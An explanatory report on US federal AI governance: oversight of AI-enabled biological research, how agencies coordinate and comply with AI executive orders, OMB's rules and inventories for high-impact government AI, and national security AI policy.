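| EO 14292 | In force | Pauses risky experiments until the new review system is ready |
| July 2026 biological research policy | In force; universities have until January 2027 to set up committees | Mostly leaves computational work alone |
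| 2024 DNA screening framework | Replaced in November 2026 | Covered DNA orders, not models |
| November 2026 DNA screening policy | Issued; full force in October 2027 | Covers DNA orders, not models |
| NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA | In force; NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a broader replacement | Laboratory tests of AI designs |
| NIH and NSF rules on generative AI | Appear to remain in force | Proposals and peer review |

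### The same model at a university and a company

Suppose a university team uses an NIH grant to train a model on public protein sequences and then design proteins that stop an influenza virus from entering cells. The training data contain no identifiable private information about living people, so the Common Rule doesn't apply. The project is still life sciences research because OSTP's definition includes bioinformatics, so the lead researcher must assess it and attest that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research. The training itself can go ahead without federal review. Moving part of the project to a country of concern would make it ineligible for funding.

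Next, the team wants to make 100 of the proteins. Encoding a protein of 120 amino acids takes 360 nucleotides of DNA, which is well above the screening threshold. The team will therefore need a certified supplier from October 2027. If it grows the proteins in modified bacteria, NIH's existing guidelines apply as well, and the university's biosafety committee may have to approve the work.

Now the team uses the model to predict which mutations would let the virus escape existing vaccines, and proposes to build the mutated viruses. The predictions alone would not be prohibited, but building the viruses very likely would be if the results could seriously harm society. The team would have to redesign the experiment to avoid that outcome, and the university committee would help it write a full risk assessment. The federal review body would then aim to make a recommendation within 90 days. If a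 funded experiment unexpectedly produced a virus that met the prohibited definition, the team would have to stop and report it within 24 hours.

The team could publish the trained model without testing whether it helps people design dangerous viruses. None of the rules in the table requires such a test for purely computational work.

A company that takes no federal money could train the same model without the attestation, and could build the mutated viruses without review by the university committee or the federal body. Its DNA supplier might screen the order voluntarily. The Federal Select Agent Program is statutory and also covers private laboratories, but it would apply only if the virus were on its list. EO 14110 required companies to report training large enough biological models, with a special, lower threshold for these models, but that requirement ended when the order was revoked.

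OSTP "strongly" encourages unfunded institutions to adopt equivalent oversight of risky experiments, and warns that failing to do so may affect their eligibility for future grants and contracts. The warning could influence a company that hopes for government work.

### Extending review to private AI laboratories

One reason to extend such review to privately funded research is that a dangerous model is equally dangerous whoever paid for it. Universities already submit to outside checks on systems much less capable than the ones companies build. The funding rule can also leave a gap when a university takes part in a company's research. In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell published a controversial experiment that had changed the news feeds of about 689,000 users to see whether emotions spread between them. Cornell's review board decided that it did not need to review the study because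 Facebook had collected the data.

Ethics review of privately funded research is also feasible. The Food and Drug Administration requires ethics review of drug trials whether or not they receive public money. At Stanford, researchers who seek grants from the university's AI institute have had to describe their project's risks to society and discuss them with a panel. More than half of those surveyed after the first year thought the process had influenced their project's design. But the trial was small, and its participants were academics who wanted the grant. A company under pressure to release a product might treat the review as paperwork.

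Delay is a serious objection. Ninety days is a long time for a company that releases a new model every few months, and the biology projects that NIH suspended in 2025 waited far longer while officials wrote the policy. Reviewers would also have to decide what counts as a project, since developers continually adjust a model during training. They could reduce the delay by reviewing a few important decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights, rather than every experiment.

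AI expertise is scarcer. OSTP requires university committees to have knowledge of the life sciences, and the fields it lists for the federal review body include cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement but not AI. The body may add other fields, but conflicts of interest would be hard to avoid because so much of the expertise is inside AI companies.

The legal objection is the hardest to answer with an executive directive. OSTP acknowledged in a footnote that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research at every US entity would require "additional statutory action". Compulsory review of AI projects without federal funding would also require legislation, although China already requires ethics committees at some companies. The Food and Drug Administration can regulate private drug trials because Congress gave it authority over drugs.

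Congress would also have to write new criteria. If it extended the Common Rule to companies, review boards would see more experiments on users but would still disregard the long-term dangers of a model. If it extended the July 2026 policy, most computational work would still not be covered. DNA screening is easier to extend, because it relies on a largely automated check at the point of sale, and AI companies have less reason to resist it. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduced the June 2026 letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both signed.

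## How guidance is coordinated across agencies

OSTP wrote the 2026 policy on dangerous biological research, but NIH and the other funding agencies have to apply it. Most AI directives spread the work much more widely. In EO 14110, Biden gave more than 50 federal bodies the main responsibility for tasks, according to *By the Numbers* (2023), an analysis from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Several White House offices and interagency councils try to keep such work consistent, but few can tell an agency what to do.

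### The coordinating bodies

OMB has the most control over agencies because it reviews their budget requests before the president sends them to Congress, and because civilian agencies have to follow its memoranda. OSTP, which advises the president and coordinates research policy, has no comparable power and can set rules only when the president or Congress assigns it that task. Its director also sits on the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body that Bill Clinton created by executive order in 1993 and that works mainly through committees.

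OMB chairs the Chief AI Officer Council, where the officials who oversee AI in each agency compare methods. Agencies generally don't have to follow NIST's technical guidance unless the president, OMB or Congress tells them to.

The National Security Council, which the president chairs, deals with defence, intelligence and foreign policy. Its staff try to settle disputes between departments and take unresolved ones to the president. The Chief AI Officer Council does not cover AI in national security systems, so civilian and security agencies receive their AI rules through separate channels. A directive on frontier models has to work across both channels, because the same model can write software for a hospital and find weaknesses in a military network.

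| Body | What it can decide | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | Rules for civilian agencies' use and purchase of AI; what goes into the president's budget request | Active |
| OSTP | Research policy, when the president or Congress assigns it | Active; its director is responsible for the draft legal definition of "super intelligence" |
| National Science and Technology Council and its Select Committee on AI | The national AI research plan and a proposed joint budget | Statutory duties continue; the plan appears to be overdue |
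| National AI Initiative Office | Nothing binding; it supports the committees | Still required by statute |
| Chief AI Officer Council | Nothing binding; it shares methods among agencies | OMB's duty to convene it runs until 2030 |
| NIST | Technical guidelines and test methods | Active; has to verify DNA screening tools |
| National Security Council | Options and advice for the president on security policy | Active; has a part in carrying out EO 14409 |

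The evidence of recent activity is weaker for the committees than for the White House offices and NIST. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, listed ten AI oversight and advisory groups, including the Select Committee and the Initiative Office. But a listed group may seldom meet, and GAO described the groups' duties without measuring how well they performed them. The list also did not include OMB, the Chief AI Officer Council, NIST or the National Security Council.

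### The structure Congress created

Congress gave AI research a more permanent structure in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The Act requires an interagency committee on AI, chaired jointly by OSTP's director and an official from the Commerce Department, NSF or the Energy Department, in annual rotation. The Select Committee, which the White House set up in 2018 with the same arrangement of chairs, now fills that role.

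The committee writes the national research plan. Each year it must also propose a coordinated AI research budget to OMB, and within 90 days of the president's budget request it must report to Congress on what the main agencies spend. The Initiative Office, inside OSTP, gives the committee technical and administrative help and is a contact point for agencies, companies and universities. Many of its staff are on loan from other agencies.

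The commerce secretary appoints experts from outside government to a third body, the National AI Advisory Committee. Congress asked it to advise on many subjects, including progress toward artificial general intelligence and whether the government is dealing adequately with safety and security. The committee must report to the president and Congress at least every three years, but neither has to act on its advice.

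None of these bodies can move money from one agency to another or make an agency start a safety programme. The committee can propose a joint budget, but OMB does not have to include it in the president's request. A president cannot abolish the structure by executive order, because a statute established it, but can leave it with little to do.

Older groups still operate beneath this structure. The National Science and Technology Council's Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, which dates from 2016, does operational work for the Select Committee, and a separate working group coordinates AI research across 32 agencies. Some duties have remained after the policies behind them ended. In 2025 the subcommittee's listed responsibilities still included bringing AI into efforts to make the federal workforce more diverse, months after Trump had ordered agencies to end diversity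 programmes. The Select Committee still had to advise a National Council for the American Worker, which OSTP told GAO no longer existed, because nobody had revoked the 2019 order that required it.

### How an order divides the work

Most tasks in an AI order have a lead agency, which is responsible for the result and normally writes the draft. A phrase such as "acting through" introduces the subordinate official who will do the work, while the department's head remains responsible. In section 4.1 of EO 14110, for example, Biden told the commerce secretary to produce guidelines for AI developers, acting through NIST's director and "in coordination with" the energy and homeland security secretaries.

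A lead agency that must act "in consultation with" another has to ask for its views and consider them, but can then decide against them. "In coordination with" usually implies that the agencies work more closely to produce a text they can all accept. Neither phrase gives the other agency a formal veto, which a drafter can provide by writing "with the concurrence of". The distinction between consultation and coordination depends mostly on custom, and the definitions in the White House text of EO 14110 include neither phrase. An agency that feels ignored has to complain to OMB or to White House staff.

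Section 3 of Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), on frontier models, makes the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) jointly responsible. They must consult the White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department (through NIST). They must also coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate". The order contains no procedure for resolving disagreements among the three lead departments, but the NSA's director alone designates covered frontier models, after consulting others.

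Even specialists have had trouble identifying the lead agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the NSA as the lead for the order's benchmarking process and for early access to models, but the Treasury as the lead for the framework through which companies disclose their models, although the order treats access and disclosure as parts of one framework. The service also told Congress that the agencies' roles in technical work such as benchmarking were unclear.

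Deadlines normally run from the day the president signs. In EO 14110, Biden set deadlines for 72% of the 150 requirements that Stanford counted, almost all of them within a year. Deadlines were most common in the safety section, where 90% of requirements had one, compared with only half in the sections on workers and privacy. Most of the remaining requirements called for continuing work, such as annual reviews.

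A deadline helps only if someone can tell whether the agency met it. In EO 14409, Trump gave the Pentagon 30 days to "prioritize the cyber defense" of its own systems. An official could satisfy that instruction with a meeting or with a billion-dollar programme. The same order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, a deadline someone can check by seeing whether the clearinghouse exists.

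Presidents can also require a report, which gives successors, Congress and sometimes the public a record to use, but EO 14409 does not require one. Its frontier model framework was due on 1 August 2026, and an official said that month that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House had still not released it in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* reported, so outsiders had to rely on officials' word that the agencies had finished it.

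### From an order to an agency plan

The guidance on agencies' own use of AI went through every stage of the process, including a change of president:

1. On 30 October 2023, Biden told OMB's director to issue guidance within 150 days, in coordination with OSTP and in consultation with a new council of agency officials.
2. OMB published a draft for public comment two days later, before the council had met. Officials must have written most of it before Biden signed the order.
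3. On 28 March 2024, the last day allowed, OMB issued the final text as memorandum M-24-10. Agencies had to name a chief AI officer. Within 180 days they also had to publish a compliance plan or state in writing that they did not use, or expect to use, the kinds of AI it covered.
4. Nineteen of the 24 major departments and agencies posted their plans by the September deadline, and the other five did so within weeks, as Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found.
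5. On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking EO 14110, Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise the memorandum. OMB replaced it with M-25-21 on 3 April, about ten days late.
6. Agencies then had until 30 September 2025 to publish new AI strategies. M-25-21 also called for new compliance plans, and OMB had to supply templates for both.

NIST's work on developer guidelines began similarly. It asked the public for information on 21 December 2023, held a workshop on secure software in January, and published drafts on 29 April 2024, according to a tracker kept by Stanford HAI and two other Stanford groups. But the process ended with NIST's publications, because developers did not have to respond with a plan. OMB could ask the Transportation Department why its plan was late, but NIST had no similar power over AI companies.

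### How well agencies complied

Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho carried out the first systematic study of compliance with AI directives, published by Stanford HAI as *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022). They examined EO 13859, EO 13960 (Trump's 2020 order on agencies' use of AI), and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They looked for public evidence that agencies had met each requirement, then searched across more than 200 agencies for plans that identified an agency's powers to regulate AI and for inventories of its own AI uses.

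A version of the study published in 2023 could verify compliance with fewer than 40% of 45 requirements. Nearly half of the agencies had not published an inventory, and only 12% of those covered by EO 13859 had published the regulatory plan. Some agencies may have complied without publishing the evidence, but several requirements were mainly meant to make information public, and an agency that had not published the document had failed to meet them.

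GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributed the poor record partly to the continued lack of government-wide guidance on how agencies should acquire and use AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, only three of those agencies had carried out any, completing four in total. One of the four was the Transportation Department's plan for following OMB's guidance, which the department could not write until OMB issued the guidance.

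Compliance with EO 14110 looked much better. After 90 days, the White House announced that agencies had completed all 21 requirements then due. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) counted a requirement as implemented only if there was public evidence apart from the White House's own fact sheet. It reported that 11 were complete and eight were in progress, and it could not confirm the other two.

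At 180 days, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm 49 of the 69 requirements that the White House described as complete.

Some of the missing evidence was withheld for good reason. The Department of Homeland Security did not publish details of agencies' assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure, and even a list of the agencies that were late could have helped an attacker find weaknesses. But security doesn't explain why a line in the fact sheet was the only public evidence of a new Transportation Department working group. The White House had also removed a central record of agencies' AI work from AI.gov, which it was using to advertise jobs and collect comments.

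GAO reached a more favourable result in 2024. It selected 13 of the order's requirements that had clear expectations for March of that year and found that agencies had fully carried out all of them. The two results are compatible because GAO can examine internal records and interview officials, while the Stanford researchers used public sources. GAO also chose a small group of management and hiring tasks, which are easier to finish and check than, say, a method for testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

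The counts also don't cover the whole time the order was in force. The Stanford team last updated its assessments in June 2024, a month before NIST's guidelines and the Energy Department's testing tools were due. Readers can therefore learn little from the published totals about the safety tasks that mattered most to frontier developers.

Stanford's January 2025 study covered 266 agencies, using information that was public by 20 October 2024. Of the 35 major and large independent agencies, 30 (86%) had filed a compliance plan or a statement about their AI use, compared with 12% for the earlier regulatory plans. The two documents differed in content, so the comparison exaggerates how much agencies' behaviour changed, but a gap that wide probably reflects some real improvement.

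Of the 42 agencies that filed a plan, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI and 25 said they were writing rules for generative AI. Only 14 specified safeguards and oversight for generative AI, and nine explained how those would work. An agency could therefore count as compliant even if its plan contained almost nothing about how it controlled the technology.

For its 2025 review, GAO counted 94 current AI requirements with government-wide effects, drawn from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. OMB was responsible for 15 of them. GAO did not assess how many requirements the agencies had met. Officials from OMB and OSTP declined to meet with GAO's auditors, although OSTP sent written comments.

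A GAO review published in 2026 looked at how agencies bought AI up to September 2025. The agencies GAO spoke with did not regularly collect and share lessons from their purchases, as HSToday's *GAO* reported, even though federal use of AI had more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. OMB had told the General Services Administration, which helps agencies buy technology, to open an online collection of purchasing resources in October 2025.

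### Why coordination fails

The most common obstacle is a lack of money. Sixty-five per cent of agencies did not specifically request funds for AI in their fiscal 2025 budget justifications, according to Stanford HAI, though uncertainty about the budget may have discouraged some. The agencies that did request funds asked for an average of $270,000 to run the chief AI officer's office, roughly enough for one or two senior employees. The Defense Department was an exception, with a proposed $435 million.

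EO 14409 has the same weakness. Trump told agencies to use existing funds, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 funding for the vulnerability clearinghouse. Because agencies budget on a fixed annual schedule and a president can sign an order at any time, a task with a 30-day deadline usually takes staff and money from other work.

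Of the chief AI officers whom agencies had publicly named by October 2024, 89% already held another senior post, often as chief information or data officer. Combining the jobs can help, since a chief information officer already controls computer systems and contracts, but it also leaves less time for AI work, including coordination. Only one agency had recruited its chief AI officer from outside government.

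Turnover adds to the problem, because staff on loan to the Initiative Office eventually return to their own agencies and political appointees usually leave with the president who chose them. Biden's EO 14110 included 21 requirements on hiring and keeping people with AI skills, more than on any other subject. The agencies needed those people for the order's technical tasks, but many of the tasks were due before normal federal hiring could have filled the posts.

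Overlapping mandates create work without making anyone clearly responsible. For example, two statutes, an OMB memorandum and an executive order all contain instructions on how agencies should buy AI, with different deadlines. An official who follows the newest one still has to check the other three. Separate mandates can be useful when they bring in different expertise, as when the Energy Department tests for nuclear risks and NIST writes general guidance. They cause problems when several bodies have the same job, or when each can assume that another is doing it.

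One late document can hold up many others. Congress told OMB in December 2020 to write guidance on agencies' use of AI, and OMB finished it in March 2024. During those three years, agencies could not write the plans that were supposed to follow from it. OSTP's late biology policy similarly held up research projects. Agencies rarely face a penalty for missing these deadlines.

Revoking an order can interrupt work that is going well. In EO 14179, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, Trump told his advisers to review all actions agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that conflicted with the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as appropriate and within the law. OMB replaced its memo M-24-10 just over six months after agencies' compliance plans were due. The White House AI Council, which Biden had created to coordinate the work,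 lost its legal basis when Trump revoked Biden's order.

Parts of the coordination system survived the revocation of Biden's order. In M-25-21, OMB kept the chief AI officers and their council. Agencies must still publish inventories of their AI uses because the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires it. Managers who had already appointed staff and catalogued their systems did not have to start again. The safety guidance for developers was less protected because no agency needed it for its own operations and no statute required NIST to finish the particular drafts Biden had ordered.

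### Central control and agency discretion

The case for central control rests partly on what happened after 2022. The Stanford researchers criticised agencies' reporting, journalists covered the issue, and Congress held hearings and asked for regular updates. Biden's staff then wrote an order with clearer tasks, named officials and more reporting, and public evidence of compliance improved. The researchers also found that requirements with deadlines are publicly verified as complete much more often than those without.

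That last finding doesn't prove that deadlines cause compliance. Drafters tend to attach dates to concrete products such as reports, which are easier to finish and verify than a duty to "consider" something. Several other things changed between the first Trump administration and Biden's order, including public interest in AI after ChatGPT's release. Still, Congress or a journalist can more easily question a named official with a deadline than an agency with a general aim.

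Agencies have good reasons to want discretion. A veterans' hospital system and a weapons laboratory face different dangers from the same model, so a single checklist would suit neither. Central offices can also become bottlenecks, as OMB did between 2020 and 2024. And when central offices judge agencies by the documents they file, agencies learn to focus on the paperwork. That incentive could explain why some compliance plans mentioned safeguards without explaining them.

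Central control also makes policy easier to reverse. An OMB memorandum can change the rules for every civilian agency on the same day, which helps if the change is good but does a lot of damage if it is a mistake. A new president needs longer to undo expertise and routines that agencies have built themselves, but that independence also lets agencies delay sensible reforms.

The White House is better placed to decide which agencies are responsible for frontier AI than how to test a model. It can name one lead, resolve disputes between security and civilian agencies, and ask Congress for money. The technical judgement has to come from organizations such as NIST, the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories, whose staff can run the tests and understand the results. In EO 14409, Trump left much of that judgement to agencies, but he divided the leadership among three departments and required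 no public account of their work. He could fix both weaknesses without exposing the classified benchmarks by amending the order to name a single lead and require an unclassified annual report.

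## Rules for the government's own use of AI

Federal agencies run thousands of AI systems. A president has more control over this use of AI than over any other area of AI policy, because the people who approve and operate the systems work for the executive branch or under contract to it. OMB sets the rules for civilian systems. National security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons, have separate rules that are partly secret.

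### From principles to duties

In December 2020, a few weeks before leaving office, Trump issued EO 13960, which set nine principles for civilian agencies' use of AI. Their AI had to be lawful; purposeful and performance-driven; accurate, reliable and effective; safe, secure and resilient; understandable; responsible and traceable; regularly monitored; transparent; and accountable. These principles alone might not be enough for an official to decide whether to approve a particular system. The order's most concrete requirement was that agencies inventory their AI uses each year and share the inventories with each other and the public, according to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*.

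Two statutes gave these duties a firmer basis. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB's guidance and the agencies' compliance plans, and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022 required the inventory. Congress also defined "agency" more broadly than EO 13960 did, so OMB's guidance covers independent regulators that the order left out.

OMB issued the guidance, known as M-24-10, in March 2024 under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memorandum distinguishes "rights-impacting" AI, such as a model that helps decide who gets a loan, from "safety-impacting" AI, such as a system that controls traffic signals. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum safeguards to both kinds. Those that needed longer had to request an extension by 15 October, as Biometric Update reported in *Federal departments, agencies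 issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*.

Trump's OMB replaced that memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It merged the two risk categories into one, "high-impact AI", and kept much of the rest, so Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stressed how little had changed. But OMB dropped some protections. M-24-10 had required agencies to tell people, where practicable, when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and to offer some of them a way to opt out. M-25-21 still gives people a chance to appeal, but someone who doesn't know a model was involved may not know what to challenge.

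OMB has since added a narrower memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which covers contract terms for language models and expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

### Which uses count as high-impact

Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

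- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and similar programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

OMB also listed 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the agency's decisions or actions. They include robots that could seriously injure someone, medical diagnosis, face recognition in police work and decisions about federal jobs. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of the reasoning, as far as the law allows.

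Agencies have to apply the safeguards only when AI is a "principal" basis for a decision. OMB recognised that AI can cause harm when it "merely informs" a decision, and that a use can be high-impact even if a human oversees it. But a tool that merely informs a decision may not meet the "principal" test, in which case the agency doesn't have to apply the safeguards.

The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, relied on this distinction in August 2026. It advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data and the reasoning before adopting the result, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The office wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies that had assumed any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of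 the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can summarise and recommend candidates, obviously influencing who gets hired, and still be exempt from the safeguards.

The office's argument works only if the review is independent. An official who reads 20 applications without seeing the AI's ranking probably supplies a separate justification for the choice, but one who starts from the ranking and has ten minutes to check it probably doesn't. An outsider would have trouble telling from the agency's paperwork which kind of review took place. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden-era rules, has suggested that it would be much easier to judge whether AI is part of the decision process at all. That test would cover many more systems, including some harmless ones, so OMB would need to set lighter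 requirements for the least risky.

### The minimum practices

Agencies must apply seven practices to each high-impact use:

1. Testing before deployment. The tests must reflect the results the agency expects in the real world. If a vendor does not share its model or code, the agency can query the system and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.
2. An impact assessment. This document covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its costs, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and when the agency will reassess it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it.
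3. Monitoring. The agency must look for harmful effects after deployment, including those caused by changes in the data or in how staff use the system.
4. Training. Operators must learn to interpret the output of the particular system they use and to manage its risks.
5. Human oversight. The agency must make someone accountable and, when practicable, build in a fail-safe.
6. Appeal. People affected by a decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
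7. Feedback. Users and the public must have a way to comment on the system, where appropriate, and the agency must use what they tell it.

A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. People should also be able to opt out when possible.

The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after determining in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and must certify each year that it is still valid. OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document that they had applied the practices. An agency must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply.

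### A fraud model, from classification to shutdown

Suppose a federal agency wants to buy a model that scores disability claims for signs of fraud. Staff first check whether it counts as AI. Any model that learned its patterns from past cases counts, however simple it is, but a fixed rule, such as flagging every claimant who changes bank accounts twice in a month, does not.

Fraud detection in government services is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. The agency could try to rebut the presumption by arguing that a high score only sends the file to an investigator, who gathers separate evidence. That argument would fail if the agency suspended payments as soon as the model flagged a claim. Even without a suspension, an investigation can delay money that a claimant needs for rent, so treating the model as high-impact is safer.

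The agency then tests the model on 100,000 past claims, of which 1,000 were fraudulent. The model flags 800 of the fraudulent claims and 2% of the 99,000 honest ones, or 1,980. About 71% of the claims it flags are therefore honest. In the impact assessment, the independent reviewer also notices that investigators used to concentrate on a few cities, so the model may have learned where they looked rather than where fraud was common.

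The agency could retrain the model on a random sample of claims, or reject it. Suppose it retrains the model, gets similar error rates without the geographical pattern, and decides that the benefit justifies the risk. The responsible official signs the assessment on the condition that payments continue until an investigator finds evidence of fraud. Investigators learn that most flags are false. Claimants can use the agency's existing appeals process, and the agency adds a way to comment on the system. It can then start using the model.

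A year later the agency redesigns its claim form, and the share of honest claims that the model flags rises from 2% to 6%. Monitoring should catch this. If the agency can't fix the problem, it has to switch the model off and go back to its old way of choosing cases, though the rest of the claims system can keep running. A waiver would be hard to justify, because the agency managed without the model before.

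As with an executive order, a claimant who lost benefits could not sue to enforce M-25-21 itself.

### What the inventories record

OMB published the latest inventory in April 2026. It lists 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies, up 105% from the 1,757 reported for 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put the increase at 69%, using a larger total for 2024. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of the 3,611 uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

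Part of the growth came from better reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began including research projects it had left out before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses of AI in 2025, or 12.3% of the total. In 2024, agencies placed 351 uses, or 16.5%, in the two older risk categories. The Department of Veterans Affairs had most of the high-impact uses in 2025, while the Department of Health and Human Services reported very few despite having the largest inventory.

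The change of definition explains some of the lower share. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 175 of those in the older risk categories had become high-impact, while agencies had downgraded 32 uses and upgraded eight. The downgraded uses included nine law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, some of which help FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Across the whole inventory, agencies put 110 uses in a new category for AI that they had presumed to be high-impact but decided was not.

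The inventory is a poor guide to how agencies use frontier models. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies can report 20 common uses of commercial AI collectively, including drafting documents and writing code, unless a particular use is high-impact. An OMB official told a conference in April that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. A chatbot used that widely may take up only one line in the inventory, even though a small experimental model gets a full entry. The inventory also omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

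### The April 2026 deadline

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies had to file their entries before the April deadline, so the figure does not show how many systems were out of compliance after it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline.

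| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; withdrew or retired four others |
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use |
| NASA | Reported that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but had not finished the independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
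| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for another |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had published no updated inventory |

Waivers were rare, and an agency has little need for them if it can reclassify a system or call it a pilot. FedScoop described one waiver, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Energy Department had waived the independent review even though it classed the tool as not high-impact.

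Homeland Security published its update in late July, almost four months late. The update filled in most of the missing safeguard information, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported that some other changes were hard to explain. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had already published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader that had been in operation since September 2025 back to pilot status. The update also revealed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

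ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, guessed that the tool had not worked as intended, so OMB's rules may have had nothing to do with its retirement.

The rules did lead some agencies to do substantive work. Veterans Affairs, for example, documented safeguards for AI that helps doctors read colonoscopies and breast scans. But each agency classifies its own systems, judges its own compliance and decides when to shut a system down. OMB can request the records behind these decisions, and it could publish its findings on the 110 disputed classifications without issuing a new memorandum.

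### National security systems before 2026

Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), issued in October 2024, came with a public framework that banned some uses of AI. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. They also could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status, or remove humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

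The framework treated other uses as high-impact, such as tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action. Agencies had to test and monitor these systems much as civilian agencies did, although waivers were available. The bans were clearer than anything in the civilian rules because officials could refuse a banned use without weighing its benefits against its risks. But many bans were qualified by words such as "unlawfully" or "solely", so they might not cover a system that combined biometric data with other information.

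The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last is the most relevant to frontier safety because it requires that people be able to detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate a system that shows it.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has set separate rules for autonomous weapons since 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them.

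The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, partly to clarify which weapons need the senior review. A Department of Defense official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that little had changed but saw this as a failure, because the Pentagon could still waive the senior review in some cases and had left key terms ambiguous, most importantly "appropriate". A defensive gun that shoots down incoming missiles may have to fire before anyone could approve it, while a drone that searches a town for several hours leaves time for a human decision. A fixed rule would suit one of these weapons badly, but a flexible standard lets the officials who apply it decide how strict to be.

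### What NSPM-11 changed

On 5 June 2026, Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The White House organised the new policy around adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. National security agencies had 120 days to change their buying procedures so that staff could quickly get the most advanced models from several vendors.

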